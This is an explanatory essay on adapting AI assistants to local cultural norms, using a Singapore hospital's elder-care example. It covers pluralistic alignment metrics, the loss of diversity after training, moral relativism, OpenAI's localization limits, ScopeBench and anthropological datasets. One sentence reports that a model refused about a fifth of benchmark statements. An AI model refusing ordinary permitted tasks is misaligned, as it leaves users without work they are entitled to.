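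Varshney proposes this design but does not test it. The paper's example of local adaptation is UlizaLlama, which Jacaranda Health made for East Africa. Jacaranda trained Meta's open model Llama 2 on 322 million tokens (word fragments) of Kiswahili and tuned it to answer questions about health, farming and other local topics. This shows that a local organisation can adapt a model's language and knowledge, which is easier than teaching it a community's duties. Learning from stories is also largely untried, though the forum post *A million authors of alignment* proposes training models on narratives that communities write.

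Duties that depend on a person's position can be unfair. Varshney acknowledges the objection that Hindu society has oppressed Dalits, tribal groups and women, and answers that its moral philosophy can be separated from caste and gender. Even so, a faithful record of one family's duties might include the rule that the unmarried daughter stays at home. Another problem is that anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model. Varshney considers this worry paternalistic and cites a 2023 argument that the added risk is negligible, but models have become far more capable since.

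### What members add, and what gets lost

A written charter can include reasons, which votes and ratings lack. Beltoft and colleagues want every provision to name its source and its authors, so that a reader who disagrees knows what to challenge. They would also mark provisions as settled, contested or deliberately left open, and keep the minority's wording beside the majority's. A later group revising the charter could then adopt the minority text instead of starting again. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also describes the Spec as evolving, though the company controls the changes.

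The word "collective" overstates the case for these methods' legitimacy. Participants voted on one another's statements in Anthropic's exercise, ranked replies on their own in OpenAI's, and talked to a chatbot in moral graph elicitation. None of the three required participants to answer one another's objections, although Huang and colleagues suggest adding such discussion. Beltoft and colleagues follow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in holding that a norm is legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. Residents with dementia are among those most affected by a charter on nursing homes, but they may be unable to take part in such a discussion.

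Other people would miss the meetings for practical reasons. A daughter who nurses her mother every evening has less time to attend than a son who pays the bills. Requiring participants to be familiar with AI, as Anthropic did, would exclude many of the oldest Singaporeans, as Re3Culture's similar requirement probably did. Requiring English, as OpenAI did, would also exclude many of them. The hospital could hold sessions in Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects, and pay for someone to look after the parent during them.

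The organisers also influence the result before anyone takes part. Seven of Anthropic's 21 opening statements came from its own constitution, though Huang and colleagues doubt that this mattered much among hundreds of others. The choice of cases probably matters more, as the choice of domain does in a survey.

A representative national sample isn't necessarily a cultural community, and Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that their constitution expresses the will of the American public. A public hospital would have good grounds for guiding its assistant with a charter written by 1,000 randomly chosen Singaporeans. It would be harder to justify presenting that charter as "Singaporean family values", and harder still to present it as the values of a particular mosque or clan association.

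### A charter on the care of parents

Suppose 200 Singaporeans, including older parents, met over several weekends and agreed on five provisions.

| Provision | What it rules out | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Children make sure that a frail parent receives care | Abandoning him | Whether paying for a nursing home is enough |
| Children respect the parent's wishes | Ignoring his refusal | Whether the refusal still holds after a second fall |
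| Children keep the parent safe | Leaving him in serious danger | How much risk he may choose to take |
| Siblings share the burden | Leaving everything to one daughter | Whether a brother's money equals a sister's time |
| Children tell the parent the truth | Lying about where the car is going | Whether to tell him that he will probably never come home |

A daughter then asks about her 82-year-old father, who has fallen twice and refuses to leave his flat. She would have to give up her job to look after him, and her brother abroad has offered to pay for a nursing home. The third and fourth provisions favour the nursing home and the second favours keeping him in the flat, so an assistant could cite the charter for either answer. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. If the hospital did the same, the model's values would decide this case instead of the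 members'.

Ranking the provisions would not help much. If safety always came first, the father could never refuse anything that reduced his risk of falling, and if his wishes always did, the family would have to leave him in the flat however often he fell. A moral graph could do better by recording, for example, that when a parent refuses help, asking what he is afraid of losing is wiser than counting his falls. But members would have to vote on that context, and on a separate one for a father who no longer remembers falling.

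The charter could specify more clearly what the assistant should do before it advises. Members who disagree about the move might still agree that the assistant should ask what the father has said, whether anyone has offered him a trial stay, and how long the daughter could manage without her salary. Huang and colleagues also suggest having participants judge a model's behaviour in particular cases. The hospital could attach such judgments to each provision. For example, "respect the parent's wishes" could include members' advice on a father who refused to move, a mother who asked to go, and a parent who changed his mind every day.

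## Handling disagreement inside the group and limits on local norms

Members who agree on a charter can still disagree about a case. Suppose the hospital in Singapore asks 100 of them about the father who refuses to leave his flat. Sixty say the family should care for him at home, 30 favour a nursing home, and 10 would let him live alone despite the risk of another fall. The hospital still has to decide what the assistant should tell the daughter.

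### Four ways to turn a split into a reply

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a system to respect disagreement. It contrasts these with the usual training methods, which fit a model to the average preference and treat the remaining variation as noise.

| Target | What the daughter receives | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The majority answer | Advice to care for him at home | None, but closest to the usual training |
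| Answers in proportion to opinion | A 60% chance of "at home", 30% of "nursing home", 10% of "neither" | Distributional pluralism |
| The range of answers | One reply that sets out all three views | Overton pluralism |
| An answer that follows her stated outlook | Advice that fits what she says she values | Steerable pluralism |

The majority answer is predictable, and it agrees with more members than any other single answer would. It ignores the other 40, however, and it takes no account of how strongly anyone feels. A builder who wants one answer but also wants to count strength of feeling can have a panel of members rate each option and then combine the ratings. Sorensen and colleagues give a formula for this:

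w<sub>α</sub> = ((1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> j<sub>i</sub><sup>1−α</sup>)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

Here j<sub>i</sub> is member i's rating, n is the number of members, and α sets how much extra weight the lowest ratings get. With α at 0, the result is the ordinary average. As α grows, it approaches the lowest rating. (At exactly 1 the formula breaks down, and the geometric mean replaces it.)

Suppose 60 members rate home care 9 out of 10, 30 rate it 2, and 10 rate it 1. A compromise, in which the father spends his days at a care centre and his nights at his daughter's, gets 6, 6 and 5 from the same three groups.

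| Option | α = 0 | α = 1 | Very large α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care at home | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Day centre | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5 |

Home care scores slightly higher on average, but it falls far behind once the unhappiest members count for more. The hospital can't work out which α to use from members' ratings of the options. The method also assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and that safety and freedom can be measured on one scale, which some philosophers deny.

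### Matching the proportions

To build the second target, the hospital needs a measure of how far a system's answers are from the group's. The simplest is total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ<sub>y</sub> |P(y) − Q(y)|

P(y) is the share of members who gave answer y, and Q(y) is the share of the system's replies that did. The result is the fraction of replies that would have to change for the two to match. A common alternative, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares both distributions with their midpoint, M:

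JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ<sub>y</sub> P(y) log(P(y)/M(y)) + ½ Σ<sub>y</sub> Q(y) log(Q(y)/M(y))

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

| System's replies (home, nursing home, neither) | TV | JS |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 60%, 40%, 0% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The middle two systems have the same total variation distance, but one of them never gives the answer that ten members chose. Jensen–Shannon divergence penalizes this omission more, though 0.06 still looks like a good match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) therefore recommends reporting missing minority answers separately. It also shows that a perfect overall score can hide large errors. Suppose 80% of adult children and 20% of older parents accept nursing homes, and the two groups are equally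 large. A system that swaps the two groups' rates still produces 50% acceptance overall, so its overall distance is 0, but its distance from each group is 0.6.

Even if a system matched every group perfectly, sampling its answers would make its advice inconsistent. If the daughter and her brother asked the same question separately, they would get different advice 54% of the time. She could also keep asking until she heard what she wanted. Even in a single conversation, a sampled reply agrees with a randomly chosen member only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), while always answering "at home" would agree 60% of the time.

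Sampling would also repeat bad advice in proportion to its popularity. If five of the 100 members would trick the father about where the car was going, one user in 20 would hear that suggestion. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest ruling out unreasonable answers first. They recommend proportional answers mainly for simulating a population, as when the hospital wants to try out a questionnaire before paying real informants. Telling the daughter that "about six in ten people here would care for him at home" would help her know what to expect from relatives without making her advice depend on chance.

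### Presenting the range, or following the user's outlook

The third target is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time. To meet it, a reply should include every reasonable answer, subject to any restrictions the builder adds, such as safety rules. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

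Wu and Bodhwani propose two scores for such replies. Coverage is the share of members' views that the reply includes, and validity is the share of the reply's views that members hold. If the assistant described home care, the nursing home and a cheaper home abroad that no member had suggested, it would score two thirds on both. A system scored only on coverage could improve its results by listing as many options as possible.

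It is hard to decide what counts as "significant". If the hospital required 5% support, all three views would qualify, but a 20% threshold would exclude the view of the ten members who would let the father live alone. Including their view also has a drawback, because three equal paragraphs would make opinion look evenly divided. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that the models of 2024 did this badly.

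A cautious reply can offend nobody and still fail to represent the group's range of views. "Every family is different, so talk to a professional" is neutral but covers none of the three views. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models covering more viewpoints tended to be somewhat less politically neutral. Researchers have done little to test coverage for particular communities. Wu and Bodhwani found four eligible papers on this kind of pluralism, all of which treated the population as a whole rather than looking at a particular country or subgroup.

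With the fourth target, the assistant follows the values the daughter expresses. If she says that children in her family look after their parents, it helps her make home care work. If she says that her father's safety matters most, it helps her compare nursing homes. This respects her values but not necessarily her father's. The assistant could also assume her views from a label. Sorensen and colleagues warn that relying on broad attributes can lead to stereotyping, and a user who mentions being Malay has not said what she thinks about nursing homes.

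Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking whether steering moves a system closer to the people it is supposed to represent:

Δ = D(unsteered answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers)

D is a distance such as total variation. Suppose 80% of older members choose home, 10% choose a nursing home and 10% choose neither. Without steering, the system's answers split 50–40–10, a distance of 0.3 from the members' answers. When the system is told to answer as an older member, it answers "at home" every time, which reduces the distance to 0.2. The score improves by 0.1, but the system now portrays older people as unanimous, so the hospital should look at the answers as well as the score.

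A model may also give the right answer for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models on decisions that organizations make. In one domain, models were about equally accurate even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the organization's way of deciding. A system could likewise recommend the nursing home to a user who cares most about her father's safety, but because it gives more weight to her career. It would then give her the wrong recommendation when his safety and her career favored different choices.

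For the daughter, using the range and the stated outlook together works better than using either alone. The assistant could first tell her what people like her relatives think and in what proportions, then ask what matters to her and what her father has said, and only then help with the option she prefers.

### How training for a culture can remove its disagreements

A target that preserves a range of views requires a model that can still produce them. Sorensen and colleagues suspected that standard alignment training makes this harder. They gave survey questions to several models before and after such training and measured the distance between the models' answers and those of human populations, using the square root of Jensen–Shannon divergence. For Japan, the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Gemma 7B and from 0.40 to 0.55 for Llama 2 13B. The distance between the Japanese and American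 publics was only 0.26. The distance rose after training in nearly all the comparisons, but the models are from 2024 or earlier.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, 2024) offers a less worrying explanation. Aligned models drop irrelevant material and write longer answers, and one long answer may cover views that the original model would have spread across several. That may be true of advice to a daughter, but it doesn't explain the results on multiple-choice questions, where a model can't include a second view.

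Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found that training models on cultural data can make the problem worse. They had six small models answer 31 World Values Survey questions as 80 real respondents from each of 14 countries, given each person's age, sex, education, class and similar details. They then trained the models on the answers of 20 other people per country and repeated the test.

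Both of their measures depend on how similar two answers are. For a question with a scale of k options, the similarity is:

1 − |y<sub>1</sub> − y<sub>2</sub>| / (k − 1)

Neighbouring answers on a four-point scale have a similarity of 0.67. For questions without a scale, similarity is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 otherwise. Alignment is the average similarity between a model's answer and the real person's. Diversity is the average dissimilarity between a model's answers for people from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100.

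| Measure | Before training | After training | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 | 37.9 |
| Share of answers that match the most common human one | 39% to 42% | 46% to 58% | 50% |
| Different options used per question | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 3.6 |

Alignment rose for every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, but the answers became much less diverse. On how often people attend religious services, the trained models mostly gave the most common answer, which 39% of people had chosen. On trust in people of another nationality, nearly all the models answered "do not trust very much" every time, although 54% of people had said "trust somewhat". The consensus study described earlier found too much agreement between models, whereas here a single model attributes nearly the same opinions to people from different countries.

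The alignment score partly explains the pattern. In the hospital's example, always saying "at home" matches 60% of members, while sampling matches only 46%, so a builder who measures success by matches with individuals will prefer the system that erased the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that training compresses cultural information into a narrow part of the network, but they don't claim to have proved that this causes the pattern.

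The test probably exaggerates the loss, because each model gave only its single most likely answer. A model that had learned the 60–30–10 split perfectly would still have said "at home" every time. The untrained models were tested the same way and their answers varied more, but they also matched real people's answers less well, so some of that variety may have been noise. The diversity score compares people from different countries, so it doesn't directly measure how much disagreement remains within one country. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test large models or other training methods.

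They also warn of harm to minorities, using the example of the Nigerian subgroup whose answers the models matched least well. The evidence is mixed, since similarity to this subgroup fell for three models after the main training and rose for the other three. The largest of these drops was from 51.5 to 37.6. When the training data left out the United States and Australia, similarity fell for all six models. A hospital that trained an assistant on Singaporean answers should therefore publish results for each subgroup, including any that got worse.

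### Using local preferences only when the context calls for them

A system can also apply a culture where it isn't relevant. In *CoCoA*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer local items only when the text contains a cultural cue. For example, a sentence about "a representative Korean dessert drink" should make *sikhye*, a sweet rice drink, more likely than espresso, but a sentence about someone drinking alone at home should favour neither.

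Lee and colleagues trained the model on the same two drinks in sentences with and without a cue. One part of the training rewards the model for preferring the local item when there is a cue, and another penalizes any preference when there is no cue. Since the items are the same, the model can't succeed by making *sikhye* more likely everywhere. A third part limits how far the model's behaviour drifts from the original in sentences without a cue.

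They measured how often a model rated the Western item above the local one. Across ten languages and four models, this rate fell from 43% to 24% in sentences with a cue. In sentences without one, it averaged 50.2%, which is nearly even. An older method for removing social bias did not distinguish between the two kinds of sentence. For Llama 3.1 in Korean, it lowered the rate from 47% to 21% with a cue and from 49% to 22% without one.

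Some failures don't show in the average. In Vietnamese, Llama 3.1 still preferred the local item in 64% of comparisons without a cue. The larger limitation for the hospital is that the study covers foods, names, places and similar items, where the right choice is usually clear once someone mentions Korea. It also treats a cue as either present or absent. A daughter who writes "my aunts will call me unfilial" is plainly asking about her relatives' expectations. If she writes only that her mother can't manage the stairs, her surname or her English may hint at a background without showing that she wants advice based on it. The assistant could ask her, but a model can't ask questions in a fill-in-the-blank test.

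### Why an accepted norm may still be wrong

All four targets are based on members' opinions, and none can show that those opinions are right. The hospital's survey found that 60 of 100 members favour home care. To conclude that the daughter should provide it, the hospital needs a further premise, such as "people should do what most of their group accepts." Another survey can't supply this premise, because it would only measure how many members accept it.

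In its simplest form, moral relativism holds that an act is right for members of a group if the group's norms approve of it. Its supporters point to how deeply cultures disagree about morality. But people can disagree about a question that has a correct answer, as traditional birth attendants and doctors in Bangladesh did about the causes of bleeding. A relativist can reply that medicine has ways of settling such disputes and ethics doesn't. Much of the debate is about whether this difference is real and, if so, whether it means that moral questions have no answers or only that the answers are hard to find.

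Simple relativism also has consequences that few people accept. If most of a community expects unmarried daughters to give up work, a woman who calls this unfair is wrong by definition. She becomes right once enough of her neighbours change their minds, even though nothing about the daughters' lives has changed. Relativism also gives no clear answer to someone who belongs to several communities. If a daughter's congregation condemns nursing homes and her colleagues approve of them, her decision to use one is both right and wrong. And people who adopt relativism out of respect for other cultures usually believe that no group should impose its norms on another, which is itself a norm applied to every group.

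Acceptance still matters, and for some norms it may be all that matters. If everyone at a table waits for the grandmother to eat first, probably no deeper fact could show that they are mistaken. Norms about caring for parents are different because someone can suffer under them, but people also make plans around what others accept. A father who gave his savings to his children because everyone expected them to take him in can fairly complain if they refuse. An accepted norm therefore gives the daughter a reason to take her father in, though his safety, her livelihood or his own refusal could outweigh it.

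Builders should separate measuring a group's opinions from deciding how a system will use them. Wu and Bodhwani note that a system for estimating public opinion should reproduce the actual shares, while one for helping people deliberate might give neglected arguments more room, and a policy concerned with fairness might prioritize the worst-served group. The hospital could use the same survey for all three purposes, but it would have to say which one its assistant serves.

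### Dissenters and people with little say

The 60% figure also doesn't show who would do the work. Suppose the 100 members are 50 men and 50 women, and the women do nearly all the nursing.

| | Favour care at home | Favour something else |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 | 10 |
| Women | 20 | 30 |

A clear majority of the group prefers home care, but 60% of the people who would provide it prefer something else. An assistant that recommended home care as "what our community believes" would be repeating the view of those who would do less of the caregiving.

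Political philosophers use the term "internal minorities" for members of a group whom its own rules disadvantage, and who may have little say even if they are numerous. Deferring to a community can make their position worse, because in practice it often means deferring to the members who already set the rules. For example, if a daughter's uncles have told her that she must stay at home, an assistant that agrees with them removes one of the few places where she might have heard a different view.

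A daughter who leaves her family may lose her relatives, her inheritance and her home. Defenders of group autonomy answer that unhappy members can leave, which is reasonable for a chess club but less so for a family. Their better argument is that outsiders shouldn't assume that anyone living under a demanding norm is its victim. Many daughters want to nurse their fathers, and an assistant that treated this wish as a symptom of oppression would be ignoring them too. The hospital can avoid guessing by asking the women privately. It should also ask what they think other women believe, since they may be wrong about one another's views.

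Changing the weights can also protect a minority, but the result depends on how the builder defines the views. If the hospital gave each of the three views equal weight, "neither" would rise from 10% to 33%. If it then split home care into "move in with a son" and "move in with a daughter", home care would account for two of the four views and so half the total weight, even though no member had changed position. Wu and Bodhwani raise this problem for any system that combines separate components equally. It is more transparent to leave the measured shares alone and protect particular people directly, for example by requiring the assistant to ask who will provide the care before it describes what most families do.

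### Where the limits come from

Any such protection overrides what some members want, and they can ask what gives the hospital the right to impose it. The people who write a moral floor against coercion, a company's safety rules or a human-rights treaty also come from particular cultures. Critics of universal standards conclude that an override just imposes one culture's norms on another.

The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Where a rule came from doesn't show whether it is right, and people made the local norms too, some of whom benefit from them. A builder who never overrides anything still faces the problem, because "follow the 60%" is also a rule that somebody chose. The objection does give the builder a reason to say who wrote the limits, keep them few, explain them in terms that the people affected can dispute, and change them if those people have the better argument.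 Human rights have support in several traditions, so they are easier to defend in Singapore than rules that only one company accepts.

OpenAI has published limits of this kind for localization, which means adapting a general system to the language, law and customs of a place. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) describes OpenAI's plans to work with national governments to adapt its models, beginning with a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia.

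| What localization may change | What it may not change |
|---|---|
| Language, accent and tone | The ban on helping with severe harms, such as violence, terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance |
| School curricula and teaching methods | The ban on uses for manipulation, exclusion or weakening people's autonomy and civic participation |
| Content that local law requires the company to omit or add | The commitment to privacy |
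| | In ChatGPT, access to trustworthy safety-critical information |
| | In ChatGPT, the substance or balance of the facts |

When the law requires an omission, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It must also mark additions. A student could then see that something was missing and look elsewhere.

OpenAI's policy leaves open whether an Estonian and a Singaporean version could give different advice about moving a father into a nursing home. OpenAI says that local systems should reflect "cultural norms and values", but the changes it describes concern language, tone, teaching and law. Advice to keep a father at home is neither a matter of tone nor one of factual balance, which must stay the same. The two versions could probably differ in which considerations they mentioned first.

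OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority and forbids localization from overriding anything above the lowest level, "guideline", except to comply with the law. A government that turns a majority's norm into law may therefore obtain changes that the same majority could not obtain through a survey. The extra commitments for ChatGPT also don't bind other companies that build on OpenAI's models, though OpenAI encourages them to follow these principles. If the hospital built its assistant on one of these models, it would itself have to adopt the rule about marking omissions.

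### Recognizing whom a norm binds

Both local norms and universal limits have a scope, the set of people whom they bind. *ScopeBench* tests whether language models recognize it. The dataset contains 2,348 norms specific to one of 49 countries, such as not standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, and 975 that it labels universal, such as the prohibition of torture. At least two of three reviewers had to confirm each label. The test distinguishes three errors:

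- **Inflation** treats a local norm as binding on everyone. An assistant would make this error if it told a Norwegian user that decent children always take in their parents.
- **Deflation** treats a universal norm as merely local, as if deceiving a father about where he is going were wrong only by Western standards.
- **Displacement** assigns a norm to the wrong community, for instance by giving a Singaporean family a rule from rural China.

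The researchers tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, with three question formats.

| Question | Deflation errors | Inflation errors |
|---|---|---|
| Is this norm universal or specific? | 0.2% to 70.0% | 1.1% to 7.6% |
| Which of four countries does it come from, or is it universal, or none of these? | 1.2% to 22.1% | 1.7% to 12.9% |
| Is it specifically tied to this country? (asked separately about each of the four) | 0% to 1.8% | 3.0% to 33.0% |

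With the first format, most models treated universal norms as local more often than they applied local norms elsewhere, but with the third format, every model did the opposite. A developer who used only one format could therefore correct its model in the wrong direction.

Part of the reversal comes from how the test defines the errors. In the third format, a model commits "inflation" if it links a norm to any country other than the listed one. A model that linked a Japanese custom to South Korea as well would count as treating it as universal, even if both countries observed it. The prompt in the first format blurs the distinction between justified norms and accepted ones. The dataset defines a universal norm as one that binds everyone, but the prompt asked the models whether a norm "applies broadly across most human societies". Equal treatment of women may bind everyone even if most societies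 don't practise it, so a model could answer the question correctly and still be marked for deflation.

In the fourth task, which was closer to a conversation, GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 statements that misrepresented a norm's scope, and each model had to say whether they were accurate. GPT-5.5 then labelled a reply "harmful" if the model accepted the mistake or corrected it with more misinformation. The rate of harmful replies ran from 29% for o3-mini to 51% for DeepSeek-V3, excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused about a fifth of the statements. Models caught most statements that presented a local norm as universal, giving harmful replies to 4% to 17% of them. They did much worse on statements that presented a universal norm as local, giving harmful replies to 48% to 87%.

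Six models classified at least 97% of the norms correctly in the first format, yet gave harmful replies to 40% to 42% of the statements. Across all 21 models, the correlation between classification accuracy and the rate of harmful replies was close to zero.

Because GPT-5.5 both wrote the statements and judged the replies, the results may reflect its own habits. The researchers checked the judging well. Its verdicts agreed with people's on 87% of 200 sampled replies. When Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok-3 each rejudged 10,500 replies, the ranking of models hardly changed, and no model's rate moved by more than 5.8 percentage points. These checks don't cover the writing, because GPT-5.5 wrote every statement. Some of the statements about universal norms may also be literally true. "In Japan, people consider torture wrong" misleads only if the reader infers that people elsewhere don't, so a model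 that calls it accurate has done less harm than the label suggests.

Of the 975 universal norms, 647 come from test sets for AI safety and ethics, 176 from human-rights and other international legal texts, 100 from medical ethics and 52 from theories of values. The researchers acknowledge that treating some protections as binding everywhere is a moral commitment that some traditions dispute. A model's deflation score therefore measures its disagreement with these sources. Disagreeing with a norm that forbids torture is a serious fault, but it is more debatable whether disagreeing with a norm from a test set that other researchers wrote is a fault.

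The dataset also leaves out much of what the hospital would need. It doesn't cover Singapore, and reviewers discarded 1,022 of the 4,345 candidate norms because they could not agree on the proposed scope. The researchers examined a sample of these and found that many were local forms of widely shared values, including conventions of respect within the family. "Children should care for their parents" is a widely shared value, and "a good daughter does not use a nursing home" is one local form of it. Labelling such a norm universal or specific would misdescribe part of it, so the hospital would have to record the duty and the local way of meeting it separately, each with its own scope.

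## How much has been recorded, and what the rest would cost

The hospital in Singapore needs norms for one group on one subject, but a company whose assistant answers people everywhere would need them for every group, on every subject its users raise. Coverage is the share of groups, domains and situations whose norms someone has specified. Anthropologists began collecting material on norms decades before anyone trained a language model.

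### What anthropologists collected

In 1949 five American universities founded the Human Relations Area Files, a research organisation at Yale that gathers descriptions of the world's cultures. Its staff index books and articles paragraph by paragraph, so a researcher can find every passage on a topic such as preserving food without knowing which words each author used. Princeton University Library's *eHRAF World Cultures* lists 360 cultures in the online collection, eHRAF, while APU Libraries, at Azusa Pacific University, give more than 400 groups and over a million pages.

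Most of this is text, which researchers have to read and turn into data. The anthropologist George Murdock did some of that work in the Ethnographic Atlas (1967), which classifies societies by traits such as whether a groom's family pays for the bride. The Atlas includes 1,291 societies and covers Africa and western North America especially well, according to D-PLACE's *Dataset Murdock et al. 1999 'Ethnographic Atlas'*.

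Neighbouring peoples often share a custom because one borrowed it from the other, so a researcher who counts both counts one custom twice. Murdock and Douglas White therefore sorted the Atlas's societies into about 200 clusters of related cultures and picked a well-documented society from each. Their Standard Cross-Cultural Sample (1969) has 186 societies, including the Mbuti of central Africa and the ancient Romans. Researchers have since coded nearly 2,000 variables for it. The current edition, Murdock and White's *D-PLACE dataset derived from Murdock and White 1969 'Standard Cross-Cultural Sample'* (2025), lists 574 variables under gender, 182 under marriage, 33 under gossip and one under games. The sample has one entry for the Chinese and none for Singapore.

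These collections are good at answering broad questions. *The Benefits and Challenges of Linked Datasets for Cliodynamics and Comparative Anthropology* (Basava, François and Whitehouse, 2023) describes a study that used eHRAF to test whether people everywhere approve of seven kinds of cooperation, including helping kin and deferring to superiors. The researchers took 60 societies with at least 1,200 pages of ethnography each and found 962 relevant examples. People treated the behaviour as good in 961 of them.

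That is strong evidence for a shared principle, but it includes about 16 examples per society across seven rules. Knowing that a people approves of helping kin is no more useful to a builder than knowing that 95.2% of Singaporeans accept responsibility for their parents.

### What the users of these records found missing

Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023), in *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, looked for five kinds of offence and four kinds of punishment in ethnographies of 131 societies, most of them non-industrial. They used one ethnography per society.

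| Offence | Share of ethnographies that discuss it |
|---|---|
| Adultery | 59% |
| Breaking religious rules | 31% |
| Breaking rules about food | 25% |
| Rape | 17% |
| Cowardice in war | 7% |
| At least one of the five | 74% |

This does not mean that 83% of these societies have no norm against rape. Their ethnographers may not have asked about it, or may have asked and left it out. Garfield and colleagues found only one explicit statement that a punishment did not occur, about a community in central Turkey where adulterers faced no material penalty. An empty cell in such a database is therefore almost no evidence that a punishment is absent. Longer books also contained more evidence of every kind of punishment, so part of the apparent variation between societies comes from how much their ethnographers wrote. Other ethnographies of the same peoples might fill some of the gaps.

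Punishment by loss of reputation appeared in 25% of the books, less often than fines, beatings or executions. Garfield and colleagues suspect under-reporting, because people gossip in private, where an outsider may never hear it. The Singaporean daughter's punishment is mostly gossip among her aunts.

Records are more complete for things an observer can see. In the codebook for the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample that SSRIC, a Californian social science council, provides, only four of the 186 societies have no data on food storage.

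Some anthropologists reject this kind of comparison altogether. One critic called it "tabulated nonsense", and others worry that the Atlas relies on at most a few observers per society, typically European men. Bahrami-Rad, Becker and Henrich (2021), in *Tabulated nonsense*, tested the Atlas by matching 317 of its societies to about 790,000 living descendants in 43 countries, nearly all of whom had answered household surveys long after the ethnographers left. They compared 12 topics that both sources cover, including a preference for sons and how long couples abstain from sex after a birth.

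The associations were all positive, although two, on farming and breastfeeding, were close to zero. The Atlas is therefore informative, but it is a weak guide to any one person. Where it records a custom of living with the husband's family that is one standard deviation stronger, a descendant is 0.8 percentage points more likely to live that way today, against an average of about 7%. Bahrami-Rad and colleagues regard such figures as a lower bound on the Atlas's accuracy, since societies have changed in the meantime. Those changes are still a problem for an assistant that has to advise people now.

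The most important complaint here is that the data are old. In the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, 56% of the data points describe the years from 1900 to 1950, and 9% describe later years. Turchin objects in *The Dangers of Building Historical Databases* that the Atlas and the sample record each society at only one moment, so researchers can't see what changed first. They also can't tell whether a norm is fading.

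The early digital versions also dropped most of the references and the coders' comments on doubtful cases. D-PLACE's *Data Sources* says that the D-PLACE database, which combines several collections and covers more than 2,000 groups, has restored them. A builder who trained a model on the older files could not have known which entries the coders distrusted.

### The reach of surveys and AI datasets

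Newer sources record answers from living people. The World Values Survey is the broadest one that builders use, and several of the datasets described earlier were made for AI. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) falls between the two because it reports a survey about norms rather than general values.

| Source | Groups | Domains | Date |
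|---|---|---|---|
| eHRAF | 360 to over 400 cultures | Whatever ethnographers wrote about | Past and present |
| Ethnographic Atlas | 1,291 societies | Subsistence, kinship, religion, politics | Mostly before 1950 |
| Standard Cross-Cultural Sample | 186 societies | Nearly 2,000 variables | Mostly before 1950 |
| World Values Survey, as used for the cultural distances above | 80 countries | Broad values, from religion to politics | 2005–2014 |
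| Eriksson and colleagues | 57 societies | How to respond when someone breaks a norm | 2021 |
| ScopeBench | 49 countries | Norms that outsiders may not know | 2026 |
| Re3Culture | 4 communities | 15 topics, through concrete cases | 2026 |
| CommunityBench | 6,919 Reddit communities | Whatever each community discusses | 2026 |

The sources with the most groups tend to have the least detail about each. Re3Culture fits the hospital's needs best, since it covers Singapore and family duties, but very few people answered each question. CommunityBench has the most groups by far, but models did worst on the small ones.

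### Competence, coverage and localization

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, read the limitations sections of 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024. The most common limitation, reported in 40% of the papers, was that the work covered only a small subset of cultures. In 28%, researchers said that their categories were too coarse to show variation within a group, and in 12%, that culture changes while their dataset doesn't. These figures count only the limitations that researchers reported, so the problems themselves may be more common.

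Zhou and colleagues distinguish coverage, which means including many cultures and many aspects of each, from competence, which means adapting a reply to a culture and knowing when not to. A system can have one without the other. For example, an assistant with information about every culture could still tell a Singaporean user about filial piety when she only wanted the price of a nursing home.

The distinction also matters for the cheapest way to raise coverage, which is to have software extract "facts" about cultures from the web. Zhou and colleagues argue that this method can yield only stereotypes. They give the example of people in the American Midwest calling fizzy drinks "pop". A Midwesterner who asks for a pop shows the habit, but the software collects sentences like "Midwesterners say pop", which express a belief about Midwesterners. Such beliefs can persist after the facts change.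 People still describe Pittsburghers in terms that come from the city's industrial, working-class past, though many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

"Only stereotypes" is slightly overstated, because a belief about a group can be true, and a Singaporean who complains online about her aunts' expectations is reporting a norm she has encountered. But the method misses whatever nobody thinks is worth mentioning. If every family in a town visits a grandmother on Sunday, few of them will post about it.

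Zhou and colleagues conclude that much of the field should aim for localization instead of general cultural competence. Software companies have localized products for decades without solving translation. A website that offers "Spanish" rarely lets the user choose a regional variety, but that decision is at least visible to everyone. Localization requires the builder to name an audience and a task, which limits how many norms the system needs. It can also reveal a better way to group users than by nationality. Zhou and colleagues suggest that for a healthcare chatbot, how well users understand medical language may matter more than which country they come from.

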